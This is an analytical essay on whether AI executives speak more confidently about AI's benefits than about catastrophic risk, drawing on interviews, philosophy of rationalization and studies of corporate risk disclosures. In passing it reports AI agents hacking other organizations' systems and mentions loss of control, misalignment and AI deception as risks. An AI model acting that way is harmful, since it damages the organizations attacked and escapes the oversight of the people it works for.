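# Asymmetric candor: AI executives' confidence about benefits and reticence about catastrophe

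## What is the charge against AI executives, and what could it prove?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their leaders often tell the public what those systems will bring. Much of what they describe is good, such as cures, cheap energy and an end to scarcity. They also talk about catastrophe, which here means human extinction or harm on a comparable scale, caused by misuse of AI or loss of control over it. Royle (2026) recalls in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with nuclear war.

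AI executives differ in how much they will say about the likelihood of such a catastrophe. Some give a probability, known in the field as their "p(doom)". Others say that nobody can know, and some of them also forecast cures and abundance, with dates. Critics see a double standard and suspect that the appeal to humility is an excuse. This double standard is called asymmetric candor, which means speaking more confidently, precisely or often about one kind of outcome than another when the evidence doesn't justify the difference.

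Two statements that Demis Hassabis, who won a Nobel Prize for work on predicting protein structures, made while he was chief executive of Google DeepMind can be used to illustrate the charge. In April 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, and added "I don't see why not", according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. The blogger Nielsen wrote in *I Don't See Why Not* that this phrase did "a lot of work" in the sentence. Three months later the podcast host Lex Fridman asked Hassabis for his p(doom). Hassabis replied that he had no number, because one "would imply a level of precision that is not there", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He said only that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible".

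About twelve minutes earlier in the same conversation, he had predicted that AI would have roughly ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century. When he explained why he had no p(doom), the things he called hugely uncertain included what AI will be able to do and how fast it will take off. So he first gave figures for the size and speed of the change, then cited uncertainty about much the same quantities as his reason for giving no figure for the danger. However, he made the Industrial Revolution comparison while explaining why society would find the change hard to deal with, so he was not simply presenting it as good news. In the p(doom) answer, he also set the good and bad futures side by side, and described solving all diseases as something "we could" do.

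### The argument in steps

The critics' reasoning goes like this:

1. The speaker declines to say how likely an AI catastrophe is, and gives as the reason that nobody can know.
2. That reason, if it is a good one, applies equally to forecasts of AI's benefits, which also concern what unprecedented systems will do.
3. The speaker makes confident forecasts of benefits anyway.
4. So the reason does not explain the speaker's silence about catastrophe.

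Many critics would like to add a fifth line, that self-interest explains the asymmetry, since frank talk of extinction could drive away customers, investors or friendly regulators. That line does not follow from the other four, and supporting it requires ruling out the innocent explanations.

The opening premise is open to question, because speakers are reticent only if they have a belief and decline to state it, or state it more vaguely than they hold it. Hassabis may have no such belief, at least not in the form of a percentage. Many people have never formed a probability for an event like this and would have to make one up if a journalist asked. A critic can still fairly ask whether he thinks catastrophe is a remote possibility or a serious one. "Probably non-negligible" partly answers that.

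Most of the dispute is about whether uncertainty, the reason given for reticence about catastrophe, applies equally to benefits. Epistemic humility means matching the confidence of a claim to the limits of one's evidence, whatever the topic. In a podcast transcript from the World Economic Forum, Hassabis himself calls what follows artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at nearly everything, "uncharted territory". That uncertainty would apply to predicted cures as well as to dangers. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Demis Hassabis* paraphrases him as arguing on another podcast, Hard Fork, that it is nonsense to put a probability on the danger because the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about it, which shows that we don't know. Experts also disagree about when AGI will come. But according to an unofficial transcript, *Full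 discussion*, the moderator of a panel with Amodei recalled that Hassabis had given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade, and Hassabis answered that he was still on about the same timeline.

One objection to the charge is that Hassabis's optimism about medicine starts from a working system. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, has covered more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use it, Fortune (2026) reports. Isomorphic Labs, the Google spinoff where he is applying it to drug discovery, had cancer drugs in preclinical trials in early 2026. Nobody has comparable data on extinctions. Predicting protein structures is still far from ending disease, and critics can reasonably say that the evidence falls well short of supporting that forecast. But the premise holds only if forecasts of benefit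 and of catastrophe are about equally ill-founded, and critics have to show that they are.

The exact wording matters to the claim that the speaker forecasts benefits confidently. In one passage of the *60 Minutes* broadcast, Hassabis said "I think one day maybe we can cure all disease", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Watch Google DeepMind CEO and AI Nobel winner Demis Hassabis on CBS*. His own post about the interview said "perhaps one day", but the ETV Bharat article that reproduces it is headlined *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*. By June 2026, the blurb for another interview, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (Nickson, 2026), said he believes AI will help cure every disease on Earth within a decade. Other people tend to drop the "perhaps" when they repeat the forecast. A critic should quote the hedged version, but should also notice that it often still gives a timeframe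 of a decade.

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that "nobody can know" does not fully explain the silence. A speaker might also think, without saying so, that journalists would quote any percentage in a headline without its context, and that this would do more harm with a figure for extinction than with one for cures. His stated reason would then be incomplete, which is a fault in someone who claims to be explaining himself, but a much smaller one than making the reason up.

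An executive can be reticent about catastrophe without being guilty of the charge. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune in August 2026 that the risk of extinction is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be a guess. Royle then asked her about Elon Musk's forecast that money won't matter by 2036 and Jeff Bezos's that millions of people will live in space by 2045. She was just as doubtful of those, and said that nobody can really predict what the future will look like. She hopes AI will help with diseases, extreme weather and industrial waste, but she didn't say when. This is one interview, and she may be less guarded elsewhere. But she works for the same company as Hassabis and gives almost the same answer about extinction, without making confident forecasts about the benefits.

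### Confidence, precision and frequency

Critics tend to use the word "asymmetry" for three things without distinguishing them. Confidence is how strongly the speaker commits to a claim. Precision is how specific the claim is, usually because it gives a number or a date. Frequency is how often the speaker raises the subject, especially unprompted.

The complaint that Hassabis is "more confident" about benefits may confuse confidence with precision. "Definitely non-zero" is a very confident statement, but it tells us almost nothing about the probability, which could be one in a billion or 90%. A forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade is precise, but it is as uncertain as possible about whether that will happen. In the Fridman interview, the clearer contrast is in precision. Hassabis gave a multiple and a duration for the size and speed of the change, but described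 the danger with an adjective.

His stated reason is also about precision. It is a good argument against giving a p(doom) of 12.5%, but a weaker one against giving a range, because a person who says "somewhere between 1% and 30%" has told listeners both what he thinks and how little he trusts his estimate. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, even a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside AI labs for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Amodei has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Musk has put the risk of extinction as high as 20%. Both figures are round, and neither man seems to be claiming a measurement. Critics can't accuse either of them of avoiding the question by declining to give a number.

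How often executives mention catastrophe is a separate question, because not knowing how likely it is doesn't justify leaving it out. Ibrahim has no estimate, and she told Royle that it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk. Hassabis sometimes raises the topic himself. He brought up the risks while answering a question from Fridman about the mathematician John von Neumann, and he spoke to CBS News about bad actors and about keeping control of more autonomous systems. Only a count across many appearances could show whether he does so nearly as often as he mentions curing disease.

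In all three cases, what the speaker says has to be compared with the evidence. A weather forecaster who is definite about tomorrow and vague about next month is being candid, because she has stronger evidence about tomorrow. A critic who has shown only that a speaker sounds different on the two subjects still has to show that the evidence doesn't justify the difference.

### Lying, withholding, self-deception and rationalization

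If the argument succeeds, some executive is keeping quiet for a reason other than "nobody can know." There are several possible reasons, and they deserve different amounts of blame.

An AI executive might be lying, which means trying to make others believe something he thinks is false. He is lying if he privately puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% but tells an interviewer that he has no estimate. If he changes the subject instead, he is only withholding, because he keeps his belief to himself without saying anything untrue. Withholding can be respectable if it is principled, meaning that he follows a rule of reticence even when doing so works against him. It is self-serving if he stays silent only when candor would harm his interests.

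Self-deception involves no secret estimate. In *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense* (2014), the philosopher Jason D'Cruz, of the University at Albany, summarizes an influential account by Alfred Mele. On Mele's view, people unconsciously weigh how much each possible mistake would hurt them, and they require less evidence for a belief when wrongly rejecting it would hurt more than wrongly accepting it. They end up believing one thing while their evidence favours the opposite. This might happen to the head of an AI company. He would give up the company for nothing if he wrongly concluded that his work endangers everyone, but he would lose very little in the short run if he wrongly concluded that the danger is too unclear to judge. If this bias led him to the second conclusion, he would be sincere when he said that nobody can know how great the danger is.

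Critics most often mean rationalization, which is giving a reason, often sincerely, for conduct that has another cause. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) give the fullest treatment in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*. In their account, a person favours a conclusion because of some factor, such as self-interest, that is poor evidence for it. The same factor then biases the search for a justification, and the person ends up endorsing one that leaves the factor out. An earlier blog post from their collaboration, *A theory of rationalization* (2015), describes the same process, in which the person comes to accept the justification as the real grounds for a belief that has very different causes. That belief can be about one's own conduct. An executive would probably be rationalizing the belief "I am right not to say more about the risk" rather than "the risk is unknown".

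In Schwitzgebel and Ellis's leading example, a newspaper seller gives a woman named Dana a $20 bill in change, mistaking it for a $1 bill, and she keeps it. She tells herself that the seller is a fool, that last week's papers were wet, and that everybody does it. None of these reasons would have impressed her if she had watched somebody else receive the extra money. They draw two counterfactual questions from cases like this. Would the person have kept the conclusion and looked for another justification if this one had been unavailable? And would the person have found the justification good enough without the preference?

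The argument about benefit forecasts is a rough way to ask an executive the second of these questions. We can't observe what he would say if he held no shares in the company, but we can observe what he says about AI's benefits, where "nobody can know" is just as available as a reason and he has no wish to keep quiet. If he makes forecasts there anyway, that is some evidence that this reason isn't why he declined to forecast catastrophe, though only some, because the two subjects differ in other ways too. Schwitzgebel and Ellis treat their questions as diagnostic, not as necessary or sufficient conditions for rationalization.

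They also insist on a minimum of sincerity, so that a deliberate lie does not count as a rationalization. D'Cruz defines rationalization differently. He describes Fred, a scholar who gets a paper back with a painstaking list of its faults and decides that the referees are lazy, conservative or out to steal his ideas. On this view, Fred is pretending to inquire rather than inquiring badly, and he aims for a story that sounds plausible, to himself as much as to anyone. In a companion paper, *Rationalization as performative pretense* (2014), D'Cruz adds that rationalizers know their considerations are not enough to establish the conclusion, and that they often use empirical claims that are hard to verify or falsify. "Nobody can know the probability" is such a claim, but many claims of this kind are true.

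If D'Cruz is right, there should be outward signs, since people like Fred avoid honest colleagues who would quickly see through their story. If Schwitzgebel and Ellis are right, an executive could search his conscience and find nothing wrong, because the biases are mostly unconscious and people reliably think themselves less biased than others. The studies Schwitzgebel and Ellis review suggest that intelligence would not protect him either, since clever people favour their own side about as much as anyone else does and have more arguments for doing so.

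The Harvard psychologist Fiery Cushman takes a kinder view of the whole business. In rationalization the act comes first, as Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes it, and the mind then constructs the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often adopts them. In one experiment he cites, researchers tricked people into believing that they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations. Those who thought that they had picked Greece began to like Greece more. Cushman thinks that this habit is useful on average, because instincts, routines and social norms often contain information that reasoning lacks. A baby that backs away from a ledge by instinct, and then concludes that heights are dangerous, has learned something true. (The psychologist Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, doubts that the phenomenon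 is as well established as all this assumes.)

On Cushman's account, an executive who avoids talking about extinction because everyone in his position does, and who only later settles on humility as the reason, might still have found a good reason. The custom may reflect long experience of how journalists treat numbers. But a custom that developed to protect companies mainly reflects what protects companies, which seems a poor guide to what the public ought to hear.

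These possibilities are hard to tell apart from outside, since the same sentence on a podcast could come from a liar, a self-deceiver, a rationalizer or an honest person with no number in mind. In a blog post, Ellis and Schwitzgebel (2018) compare rationalization to crime because it needs a motive and an opportunity. Executives have the opportunity, since nobody can check a p(doom). The motive is less straightforward than critics assume, because if alarm can sell shares, silence isn't always the profitable choice. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios reports that some people took the statement for a gaffe and others for fear marketing ahead of the company's share sale.

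### What follows if the charge sticks

Proving the charge would show that an executive's stated reason is not the reason he acts on, and that listeners should trust his account of himself less. It would not show that AI is dangerous. An executive might be too embarrassed to share his estimate of the chance of catastrophe even if it was only 1%, and his estimate would be only one informed person's opinion.

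Proving the charge would not show that the humility argument is unsound either. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Schwitzgebel and Ellis recall the chemist who saw the structure of benzene in a dream. The dream did not matter once he could defend the structure to his peers. The case for refusing to give a p(doom) has premises that anyone can examine, for instance that there is no record of similar events to count and that experts disagree widely. If those premises are good, a self-interested person can use them too. Ibrahim uses similar premises without the inconsistency, and discrediting Hassabis would not affect her version.

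A related mistake, the tu quoque (Latin for "you too"), is to answer an argument by pointing out that the person making it doesn't live by it. A doctor who smokes can still be right about smoking. Pointing to the forecast about disease shows that Hassabis's two statements are hard to reconcile, but not which one he should give up. He could resolve the conflict by estimating the danger, as most of his critics want, or by no longer giving dates for the end of disease. A critic who accepts the humility argument should be satisfied with the second option.

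An AI executive's motives are proper evidence when the public has to decide whether to take his word. If the public could judge the arguments, it would be enough to consider those and ignore who makes them. But when the head of an AI laboratory says "nobody can know", he is offering both an argument that others can weigh for themselves and testimony that he has seen what is inside these systems and found nothing there that would let anyone judge the risk. Outsiders can't check that testimony, so they have to decide how far to believe him, and his motives bear on that decision. Schwitzgebel and Ellis make the same allowance for a reader who comes across a study from an ice cream makers' lobby showing that ice cream prolongs life. They say the reader is right to start out suspicious and look hard for the flaw, and commits no fallacy in doing so.

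They have two further replies to the view that only the quality of arguments counts, and both apply to AI. First, quality is hard to judge on the questions where people rationalize most, so bad arguments aren't reliably rejected. This gets worse when everyone's biases favor the same conclusion, as they might among a few companies with similar things to lose. Second, rationalization undermines criticism. When someone offers his real reasons, others can ask whether the claim is true and whether those reasons support it, and a good objection might change his mind. When the reasons are a front, an objection won't change his mind, because he will find another reason.

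An executive's refusal to estimate the risk of catastrophe tells a listener more about his private estimate when the refusal is self-serving than when it is principled. If he follows a strict rule against giving probabilities, he says "nobody can know" whether his estimate is high or low, so a listener learns nothing about it. A self-serving speaker with a low estimate would usually be glad to announce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he says "nobody can know" 90% of the time when his estimate is high and 30% of the time when it is low. A listener who started at even odds should then move to three to one that the estimate is high. This is still evidence only of the speaker's opinion, and the inference fails if he thinks that a little alarm is good for business.

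Critics can be suspected of rationalizing too. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that jumping to the conclusion that other people are rationalizing can be a way to avoid answering them. Two parties who each see bias in the other also tend to trust each other less with every exchange. Schwitzgebel and Ellis allow that people may start with a biased opinion and later find good grounds for it, which then become their real grounds. An executive may have started saying "nobody can know" because it was convenient, and may say it now because he has thought about it and believes it. His forecasts of benefits could help show whether he does, since he would presumably have started to hedge those as well.

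## What have AI leaders said about benefits and about catastrophe?

Public statements by AI leaders follow roughly four patterns. The first group is confident about the benefits of AI but says that nobody can judge the danger. The second won't forecast either, the third makes forecasts about both, and the fourth is sure that there is little to fear. The usual charge of asymmetric candor fits only the first group, since the second and third treat benefits and danger alike and the fourth doesn't plead ignorance about the danger. Hassabis comes closest to fitting the charge, but his record is more mixed than one pair of interviews suggests.

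### Hassabis

Hassabis has hedged his forecast about disease in different ways. Nielsen quotes him on *60 Minutes* putting a "maybe" before "within the next decade or so". TIME reports him saying that if researchers succeed in building AGI, all human diseases will be a thing of the past, and energy will be free and carbon-free.

Hassabis's forecast depends on human-level AI, and he has elsewhere given even odds of that arriving by the end of the decade. *The Day After AGI*, Digital Watch's summary of his panel with Amodei, reports why he doesn't expect it sooner. He said AI is advancing fast in coding and mathematics, but the natural sciences are harder because somebody has to run experiments to check the answers. Medicine also needs experiments, so the same caution applies to predictions that AI will end disease.

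Some of his other forecasts are at least as bold. In June 2025, Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, reported Hassabis's claim that AGI would let us colonize the galaxy "beginning in 2030". Wilkins' summary includes no condition, but Hassabis may have attached one, since other people had dropped the "perhaps" from his disease forecast only weeks earlier. In February 2026, Fortune reported his belief that drug discovery could become "1,000 times more efficient" once computer simulation replaces much of the laboratory work. Isomorphic also hoped to have its cancer drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2026, a more modest hope that anyone will be able to check in January 2027.

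Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. In August 2026 he and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while continuing to lead Isomorphic. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that AI could best prove its value by helping to "finally cure diseases like cancer". This time he gave no date and didn't mention curing all disease. The change might mean that he has started to take his own argument about uncertainty more seriously. But the missing date is weak evidence of that, because few people would put a timetable for curing cancer in a note to employees about a reorganization.

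Hassabis often talks about the danger. At an Axios summit in San Francisco, he said that his p(doom) was "non-zero" and that the risk deserved very serious thought and precautions (Developpez, *Demis Hassabis parle de « Probabilité non nulle de désastre »*). He also said that cyberattacks on energy and water systems were almost happening already, though perhaps not yet with very sophisticated AI. In May 2026 he said at Stanford that humanity had "little margin for error" over the next decade. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) adds that he said the public was "right to be concerned" and disagreed with people in the industry who think the risks are overblown. McDowell (2026), who produced the recording of that talk, highlights his worry about a "race to the bottom" among the leading AI labs.

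Hassabis spoke openly about AI's risks at a summit in Dublin a few months later. Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* reports that he said AI "systems are not healthy yet", referring to recent cases in which AI agents had hacked other organizations' systems. He didn't think these were major incidents, but he asked companies and governments to work relentlessly on secure places to test such agents before releasing them.

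Hassabis avoids saying how likely a catastrophe is. According to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a third-party summary of an interview, he refused to quantify the risk. In the same interview, he said he expected AGI in five to ten years and thought it would probably take one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Nobody can know when a breakthrough will come, so he gave a wide range. He could do the same for the likelihood of catastrophe, so the critics have a point about precision.

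Hassabis has already gone further than "non-zero" in one respect. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, notes in its survey of what AI companies say that he, Ibrahim and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The statement ranks the risk with nuclear war, which few people would do for a one-in-a-billion risk, so signing it implies that the signer thinks the probability is large enough to act on. It doesn't imply any particular figure, because the stakes are so high that a person could reasonably prioritize quite a small probability.

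He made his fullest appeal to ignorance in a proposal for governing advanced AI, which he published after the Stanford talk. "Nobody in the world knows for sure what is going to happen from here", he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. He gave this uncertainty as a reason to act, even though his proposal would restrict his own employer. He wants the United States to set up an industry-funded standards body to develop tests for the most capable models. The tests would be voluntary at first and mandatory later, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

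Hassabis concluded that "cautious optimism" is the correct strategy. Uncertainty supports the caution, but it is hard to see how it supports the optimism. If nobody knows what will happen, nobody knows that it will probably be good. He might answer that he was describing a policy of continuing to build AI with safeguards, which doesn't need a forecast. But he also made forecasts in the proposal. He thinks AGI is probably only a few years away, and he repeated his comparison with the Industrial Revolution.

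### Ibrahim and Musk

Ibrahim, who won't forecast either extinction or abundance, told Royle that the pandemic was a reminder that catastrophic risks aren't always the ones people see coming. She said that during earlier waves of technology, such as the internet and social media, people making investment decisions didn't discuss the risks as they should have. She could make this criticism of her own industry without giving a p(doom). She said she thinks more about how to get to a future than about what that future will be.

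She is consistent, so she can't fairly be accused of a double standard, but she could still be wrong. Someone who is equally vague about medical benefits and extinction is being too vague about whichever has better evidence.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has forecast both abundance and disaster. Royle quotes an interview with The Economist in which Musk claimed that money won't matter by 2036. He expects robots to bring prices down and governments to pay a universal high income. The Future of Life Institute has collected a decade of his statements about the danger. In 2014 he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". In September 2023 he told senators that there was "some chance – above zero –" that AI would kill everyone, much like Hassabis's answer. A year later, at a summit in Saudi Arabia, he gave a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad", which could include outcomes well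 short of extinction. By 2025 he was predicting that AI, rather than humans, would be in charge in the long term.

Musk gives figures and dates, so critics can't accuse him of hiding behind uncertainty. They could argue instead that he has no good basis for his forecasts, or that the forecasts don't fit together, since it isn't obvious what good a universal high income would do if AI goes bad. The same applies to Amodei when he puts a figure on the danger, as he has done. Musk's answers also show that a leader can go from saying the risk is "above zero" to giving a rough range within about a year, even though it is hard to think of anything that could have made the probability measurable in that time.

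### Huang, Zuckerberg, Nadella and Bezos

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the leading AI chipmaker, Nvidia, told *CBS Sunday Morning* that there was "0% chance" that AI would end the world by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* reports the interview by way of Bloomberg. Huang was responding to Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had put the chance of extinction above 10%. But Hubinger's estimate covered the next decade, more than twice as long as the period Huang was talking about. They could both be right if most of the danger comes after 2030.

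No one could justify a probability of literally zero, because no evidence could change the mind of someone who really held it. Huang probably just meant that the idea is absurd. Either way, his fault is overconfidence rather than selectively pleading ignorance. In 2023 he told Stephen Witt of the New Yorker that he had never worried about the technology. "I know how it works, so there's nothing there", he said, as quoted in the journalist Lovely's collection of executives' remarks. Pointing out that Huang is confident about other things doesn't refute his claim. A critic has to argue about the danger itself, for instance by asking whether someone who knows how a system processes data can predict what it will do.

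Huang also said that people who warn about the end of the world while building AI "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", perhaps politics or a desire for attention. Like the critics of silent executives, he infers a hidden motive from conduct that looks odd, without first ruling out the innocent explanation. Here, that explanation is that Hubinger believes what he says and thinks the work is worth doing anyway.

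Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has dismissed some dangers and accepted others. In 2016 an interviewer asked him whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he said "more hysterical", according to Lovely. He compared it to people in the 1800s worrying about plane crashes, and said that blocking technology that could prevent car accidents and treat disease was probably one of the worst things anyone could do. In April 2024 he made a narrower claim, saying he thought nothing he or others in the field were working on for the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risk.

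In another 2024 interview, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, Zuckerberg said he lost sleep over an untrustworthy government or company getting hold of very powerful AI. He also said it made sense for people to focus on bioweapons, and he described deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks". So he took misuse seriously and largely set aside loss of control, though either could lead to a catastrophe. These remarks are old for this field, and he may put things differently now.

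Satya Nadella of Microsoft doesn't fit any of the four patterns neatly. When WIRED asked him about superintelligence in June 2023, he said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", because it would mean abundance for 8 billion people. Earlier that year, *CBS Mornings* had asked him whether AI might go wrong in a way that is "lights out for humanity". He replied that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and that the way to deal with it was to make sure it never did. He suggested starting with uses where people are unquestionably in charge.

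Nadella described how bad the outcome would be and what to do about it, but not how likely it was. Critics may well think he dodged the question, but he didn't claim that nobody could answer it. His confidence about abundance therefore doesn't contradict any reason he gave for saying so little about the danger, and the argument against Hassabis doesn't apply to Nadella.

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told Lex Fridman in December 2023 that "even in the face of all this uncertainty", he thinks AI is much more likely to help humanity, or even save it, than to destroy it. He may be wrong, and he gave no percentage, but he told listeners which outcome he thinks more likely and roughly by how much. When Fridman asked Hassabis for his p(doom) a year and a half later, Hassabis could have made a similar comparison without claiming any precision.

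### What companies put in writing

Journalists and campaigners usually pick quotations like these because they are striking, so a collection of them can't show how often AI leaders talk about either subject. A few researchers have made systematic counts, but mostly of what companies write in official documents, not what their leaders say in interviews.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied 200 of the world's largest listed companies, made up of the top 100 by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company and any other documents they could find in which a company discussed AI risks or how it governs AI. A language model coded each relevant passage for whether the company acknowledged any of 24 risks, and human reviewers checked the results. A company counted as acknowledging a risk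 if it recognized that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't describe any response.

Even by this lenient standard, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight points. The companies that acknowledged risks mostly chose familiar ones. Of the top 100, 41 acknowledged discrimination and 35 acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, a category that covers both ordinary malware and weapons of mass destruction. Only four acknowledged that AI systems might acquire dangerous capabilities, and only two acknowledged misalignment, or AI systems acting against human goals or values.

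None of the 100 acknowledged that competition might lead developers to release unsafe systems. Alphabet is in the sample, yet Hassabis worried at Stanford about a very similar risk, a "race to the bottom". An executive evidently can speak frankly on stage about a risk that his company leaves out of its official documents.

Most of these companies only use AI or build specialized tools with it, so their saying little about misalignment is unsurprising. The 13 that develop general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, have less excuse for saying little about it. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. The sample is so small that one more company acknowledging misalignment would have raised the figure from 15% to 23%. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private companies when Saeri and colleagues drew it up.

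The researchers compared these results with the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk and found no relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how often companies acknowledged it. The experts' worst category started at around a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. The finding doesn't prove that companies are hiding anything. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company may recognize and manage a risk without saying so, or may mention one without doing anything about it. They also invited companies to correct errors or add missing documents, but only 16 replied.

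Companies look more forthcoming about AI risks in studies of their annual reports. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports that US public companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the section on risks rose from 4% in the reports for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. The share that mentioned it in the section describing the business rose more slowly, from 12% to nearly 25%. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI only as a risk, and 7% mentioned it only as part of their business.

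These disclosures emphasize AI's dangers more than its benefits. But the law requires companies to disclose significant risks to themselves or their shares, and investors can sue over what they leave out. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found legal and competitive risks most often. A company can warn shareholders that it may lose a lawsuit over AI or fall behind its rivals without having any view on whether AI might kill everyone.

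*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) comes closest to counting both sides. It used a language model to sort passages from 9,821 annual reports by UK-listed companies, recording separately whether a company described its own use of AI and whether it named AI as a risk. From 2020 to 2025, the share of reports describing AI use rose from 13.8% to 45.2%, while the share naming AI as a risk rose from 2.8% to 41.2%, so the gap narrowed from 11 to 4 percentage points. The figure for use is probably more inflated, because in a check against human labels, only 57% of the passages the model classified as describing AI use did so, compared with 82% of those it classified as naming a risk.

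Many of the mentions of risk are vague. Jaworski and Sutton classified the risk disclosure as substantive in only 4.3% of the 2025 reports. To qualify, a company had to describe a specific mechanism and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. A warning that AI is evolving rapidly and may affect the business counts as a mention, but it could apply to any company. If companies were much more specific about what they gain from AI than about what could go wrong, a count of mentions would miss that asymmetry in precision. However, a company's statement that it uses AI is not comparable to a prediction that AI will end disease, and none of the study's ten risk categories covers extinction or loss of control.

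An indicator that the Future of Life Institute updated in November 2025 describes, without any counts, how openly eight AI companies and their leaders talk about extreme risks. The institute found that Anthropic's leaders raise these risks regularly and without prompting, and that OpenAI's leaders sometimes raise them. Google DeepMind's corporate communications rarely mention them, though its leaders often do in interviews. xAI publishes nothing on the subject, though Musk talks about it a great deal. The chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai signed the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it, but the company's official communications don't mention extreme risks.

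The institute has a cause to promote and chose the quotations that support these judgements, so the judgements are more useful as a guide to who has said what than as a measurement. It bases its verdict that Google's leaders, unlike DeepMind's, don't discuss extreme risks partly on Pichai's remark, around the 2025 Paris AI summit, that the biggest risk "could be missing out". But in 2023 Pichai told *60 Minutes* that the downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of it. The presenter, in a voice-over that Lovely quotes, then explained this as a matter of disinformation and fake images.

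None of this research compares what companies or their leaders say about catastrophe with what they forecast about benefits, and nobody seems to have published a study that does. Researchers would need every interview a leader gave over some period, including the unremarkable ones. For each claim, they would have to record how firmly the leader made it, whether it came with a number or a date, and who raised the topic. The interviewer's questions could make a large difference, because journalists often ask AI executives how likely AI is to destroy humanity but seldom seem to ask how likely it is to end disease.

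## Does confidence about benefits commit a speaker to a view on catastrophe?

A speaker who is confident enough that AI will produce cures has also limited how likely he can consistently think a catastrophe is, because a catastrophe would prevent the cures. Both forecasts also depend on how capable AI becomes and how soon, so he can't be sure about one and have no opinion on the other, as he could if they were unrelated. Even a complete count of what AI leaders say would not show whether their statements conflict.

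### The premise both forecasts share

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay about AI's benefits, Amodei defined "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, and its owners could run millions of copies at once. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay about the dangers, he repeated this definition and said he was now following the same premise to its unsettling conclusions.

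Each forecast therefore has two parts, which are the chance that AI this capable arrives in time and the chance of the outcome once it has arrived. Let K stand for the arrival of powerful AI, B for a world in 2036 where people no longer suffer from some disease, and C for a catastrophe by 2036. Then, roughly:

P(B) = P(K) × P(B given K)

P(C) = P(K) × P(C given K)

This leaves out cures that researchers would find without powerful AI and catastrophes that people might cause with weaker systems. It also treats "in time" as the same date for both, although a cure needs AI to arrive earlier to leave time for testing. A catastrophe could happen soon after the AI arrives, so its P(K) is, if anything, higher.

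If a benefit depends on powerful AI, it can't be more likely than the arrival of that AI. Someone who sees an 80% chance that AI will end cancer by 2036 must think that powerful AI is at least 80% likely to arrive in time. He can't then refuse to discuss catastrophe on the grounds that nobody knows how capable AI will become, because he has already taken a position on that. He can still say that he doesn't know what such AI would do.

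Hassabis has given even odds of human-level AI by the end of the decade. If cures would take another five years, he can't put the chance of ending disease by 2035 above 50%, so his "maybe" is about right. Amodei has been more confident about capability. At Davos in January 2025 he guessed that AI would be better than all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, according to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025). A year later he saw "a very strong chance" of powerful AI within the next few years, so most of his remaining doubt must be about what happens after it arrives.

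### The bound

If B and C can't both be true, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1:

P(B) + P(C) ≤ 1

A speaker who gives an 80% chance that a disease will end has therefore put the chance of catastrophe at 20% or less. He might think the risk is 15% or one in a million, and no one can tell which from his forecast about the disease. But he can't claim to have no view, because he has ruled out every figure above 20%.

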